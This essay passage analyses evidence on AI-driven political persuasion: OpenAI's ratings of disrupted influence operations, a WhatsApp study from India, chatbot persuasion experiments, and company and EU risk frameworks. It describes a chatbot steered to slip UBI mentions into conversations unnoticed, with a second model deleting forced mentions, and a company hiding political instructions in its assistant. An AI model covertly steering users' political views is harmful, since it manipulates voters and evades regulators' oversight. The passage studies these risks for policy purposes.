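OpenAI rates the covert influence operations it shuts down on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far a campaign spreads. A Category One campaign stays on a single platform, with no sign that real people picked up the message. In Category Five, celebrities or other prominent figures repeat the message. Tadepalli's claim that these operations achieve little relies on OpenAI's first report, in which none scored above two. OpenAI's 2026 reports show a wider range of ratings.

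| Operation | What ChatGPT did | Category |
|---|---|---|
| China-linked accounts criticising US tariffs and technology policy (June) | Wrote comments and drew cartoons for X | One |
| Russia-linked "International Burke Institute" (August) | Wrote posts promoting a fake think tank | Low end of Three |
| Russian "Dark Clark" operation in Latin America (October) | Mostly wrote reports for the operators' superior | Five |

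Most posts by the China-linked accounts drew little or no reaction, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a more elaborate effort, the Burke Institute, whose website had an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia and a list of eminent experts. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The operation's typical posts got few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Someone could also plant a site like this for chatbots to cite, but OpenAI does not report that any chatbot cited this one.

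Dark Clark is the first Category Five operation that OpenAI has disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). It ran a front organisation called the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and some of its work seemed designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. So at least one such operation has reached a real audience, contrary to the earlier claim that none had.

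The operation is still poor evidence of AI persuasion. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the operatives used the chatbot to update their bosses. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), much of what the centre published was research by local staff who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operatives did use ChatGPT to fake some leaked documents, but the operation's reach probably owed more to a plausible institution and real employees than to anything a chatbot wrote.

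The Iranian operation in the same report, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, also used other people's audiences by placing almost 100 articles under invented journalists' names. This fits an earlier finding in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) that engagement depended more on the popularity of the posting accounts than on whether the content was AI-generated.

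Like the ratings in OpenAI's first report, these measure only how far the operations OpenAI caught had spread, so an operation can reach Category Five without changing anyone's mind.

Evidence from India suggests that AI content was also a tiny share of what voters shared privately. *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections* (Chauchard and Garimella, 2026) analyzes WhatsApp data donated by 3,547 people in Uttar Pradesh from the months around the 2024 general election, including 2.1 million images. AI had made about 1.1% of the images (0.9% to 1.8%), and only 3.7% of the AI images that the researchers found were explicitly political, which works out to about four political AI images in every 10,000. Most of the other AI images were greetings, devotional pictures and art. AI images were also less likely than others to spread widely. But the study covers one Indian state in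 2024 and leaves out text, and its first filter missed about half of the images from one of the most realistic generators.

Of these explanations, inattention limits the influence of fake accounts the most. Their posts also lack the long conversations, answering a person's objections with facts, that made chatbots persuasive in experiments. Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that AI is unlikely to shift election results much in the near future but could steadily erode trust in institutions. Experiments that measure support for a candidate or a policy would not measure that harm.

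### Where voters have the least protection

The commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* notes that in Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots arguing for well-known national candidates persuaded only people who initially opposed those candidates. Voters have less prior knowledge and fewer settled opinions in primaries, ballot measures and contests between little-known candidates, so chatbots may be more persuasive there.

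Small electorates make these contests easier to tip. In a primary with 20,000 voters and a margin of 200 votes, the result changes if 101 people switch sides. If 8% of the voters, or 1,600 people, ask a chatbot about the race, slanted answers would have to win over only 7% of them.

Such contests are also the hardest to check. Anthropic's prompts covered voting procedures, polling, candidates and key races. No company could run 600 prompts for every judgeship and school board in the country, and independent auditors have less money.

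A single dominant assistant would add to these threats. If two assistants with equal audiences lean in opposite directions, the votes they change cancel out in the result. When one assistant has most of the users, no other assistant offsets its lean, and its errors about an obscure candidate reach almost everyone who asks a chatbot about that candidate.

### What could make the risk grow

Free Systems reports that the political share of Claude conversations rose by about 20% in states with primaries in May 2026, from a base of only half a percent. Bailey and Torres (2025) observe in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that chatbots are increasingly replacing search engines, which would bring in people who never set out to discuss politics with an AI. Velez and colleagues note that the people who raise politics with a chatbot today are probably the most engaged, and their views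 are the hardest to change. If use spreads to less engaged voters, the average persuasive effect could rise along with the number of conversations.

Users' trust in a chatbot platform could also grow over time. During the first four weeks of Velez and colleagues' experiment, participants' trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. But there is little evidence that persuasion gets stronger with time. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks of treatment showed no detectable effect in any week and no upward trend, although each included only one question about UBI and most participants had not yet encountered the subject.

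Exposure increases with time. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had encountered UBI, so the researchers added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and began suggesting economic topics for conversation. They estimate that reaching 60% would have taken 11 more weeks without these changes, time a company could gain by starting earlier.

The danger from better models is less clear than it seems, because they mostly improve at persuading people who are listening, which chatbots can already do. Simon's argument implies that further gains of this kind would change few votes while most people aren't listening.

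A better model might, however, raise exposure by using more of its chances to mention a topic without sounding odd. Velez and colleagues' chatbot used only about one in nine of its chances to mention UBI. A second model checked each mention, and if one looked forced and came in the last paragraph, the platform deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

### What companies and the EU measure

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tests models for severe risks. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on campaign use and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

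OpenAI returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and EU rules. The framework lists election interference under "harmful manipulation". OpenAI sets risk levels for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, but not for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing before release.

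Field evidence supports that argument, since a test before release can measure only acceptance. But the monitoring OpenAI describes covers misuse and safety incidents, not how often ordinary users hear a political argument.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does set a threshold, though it is also exploratory. A model crosses it when it can manipulate people in ways that systematically and substantially change their beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm is likely to result. Google considers audience size only for models that have crossed the threshold, when it judges how much risk remains after its safeguards. A model below the threshold counts as acceptable however many people use it, so an assistant with a one-point effect and 100 million users would presumably pass.

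Google's tests also measure manipulation, which is narrower than the persuasion measured in the chatbot experiments. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India, on subjects including investments and dietary supplements. The studies measured how often a model tried manipulative tactics and whether it changed minds. Success in one field did not predict success in another, so the results are weak evidence about elections. King also cautions that behaviour in the laboratory may not predict behaviour outside it.

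King distinguishes manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses, from rational persuasion with facts and evidence. Chatbots in the political experiments persuaded mostly with factual claims, some of them false. An assistant that gave voters 25 true claims for one candidate and none for the other might not count as manipulative.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the AI Act, comes closer to taking exposure into account. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines harmful manipulation broadly enough to include persuasion of large populations, and it treats a model's reach and number of users as sources of risk. Companies that sign also agree to monitor a model's effects after release, but they must define risk levels by what the model can do, and using measures such as reach is optional.

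The code also appears to require more than OpenAI has published. It requires signatories to set levels for four listed risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI's public document is a summary, so the full version may contain levels for harmful manipulation.

The European Partnership for Democracy (2025), commenting on the code, called its language on democracy abstract and wanted it to name concrete threats such as vote suppression. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained powers to enforce the rules behind the code by requesting information, inspecting models and ordering recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Two weeks earlier, the Commission's AI Office had discussed with signatories how data on real-world use could support their risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

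These schemes mostly assume that someone other than the company misuses the model, so none of them fits well when a company steers its own assistant. Google relies on background checks and access restrictions to prevent misuse by insiders. These might have stopped an employee from changing Grok's instructions without permission, but they would not stop a decision by management. The EU code is more useful here because signatories must include the system prompt in the report they file with the AI Office before releasing a model. A company that later added a hidden political instruction would be departing from what it had told the regulator.

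Companies could measure exposure with data they already hold. Anthropic has published the share of Claude conversations that concern elections and the share that ask for a voting recommendation. Companies could also report how often their chatbots argue for one side of a political question and how many users see those arguments.
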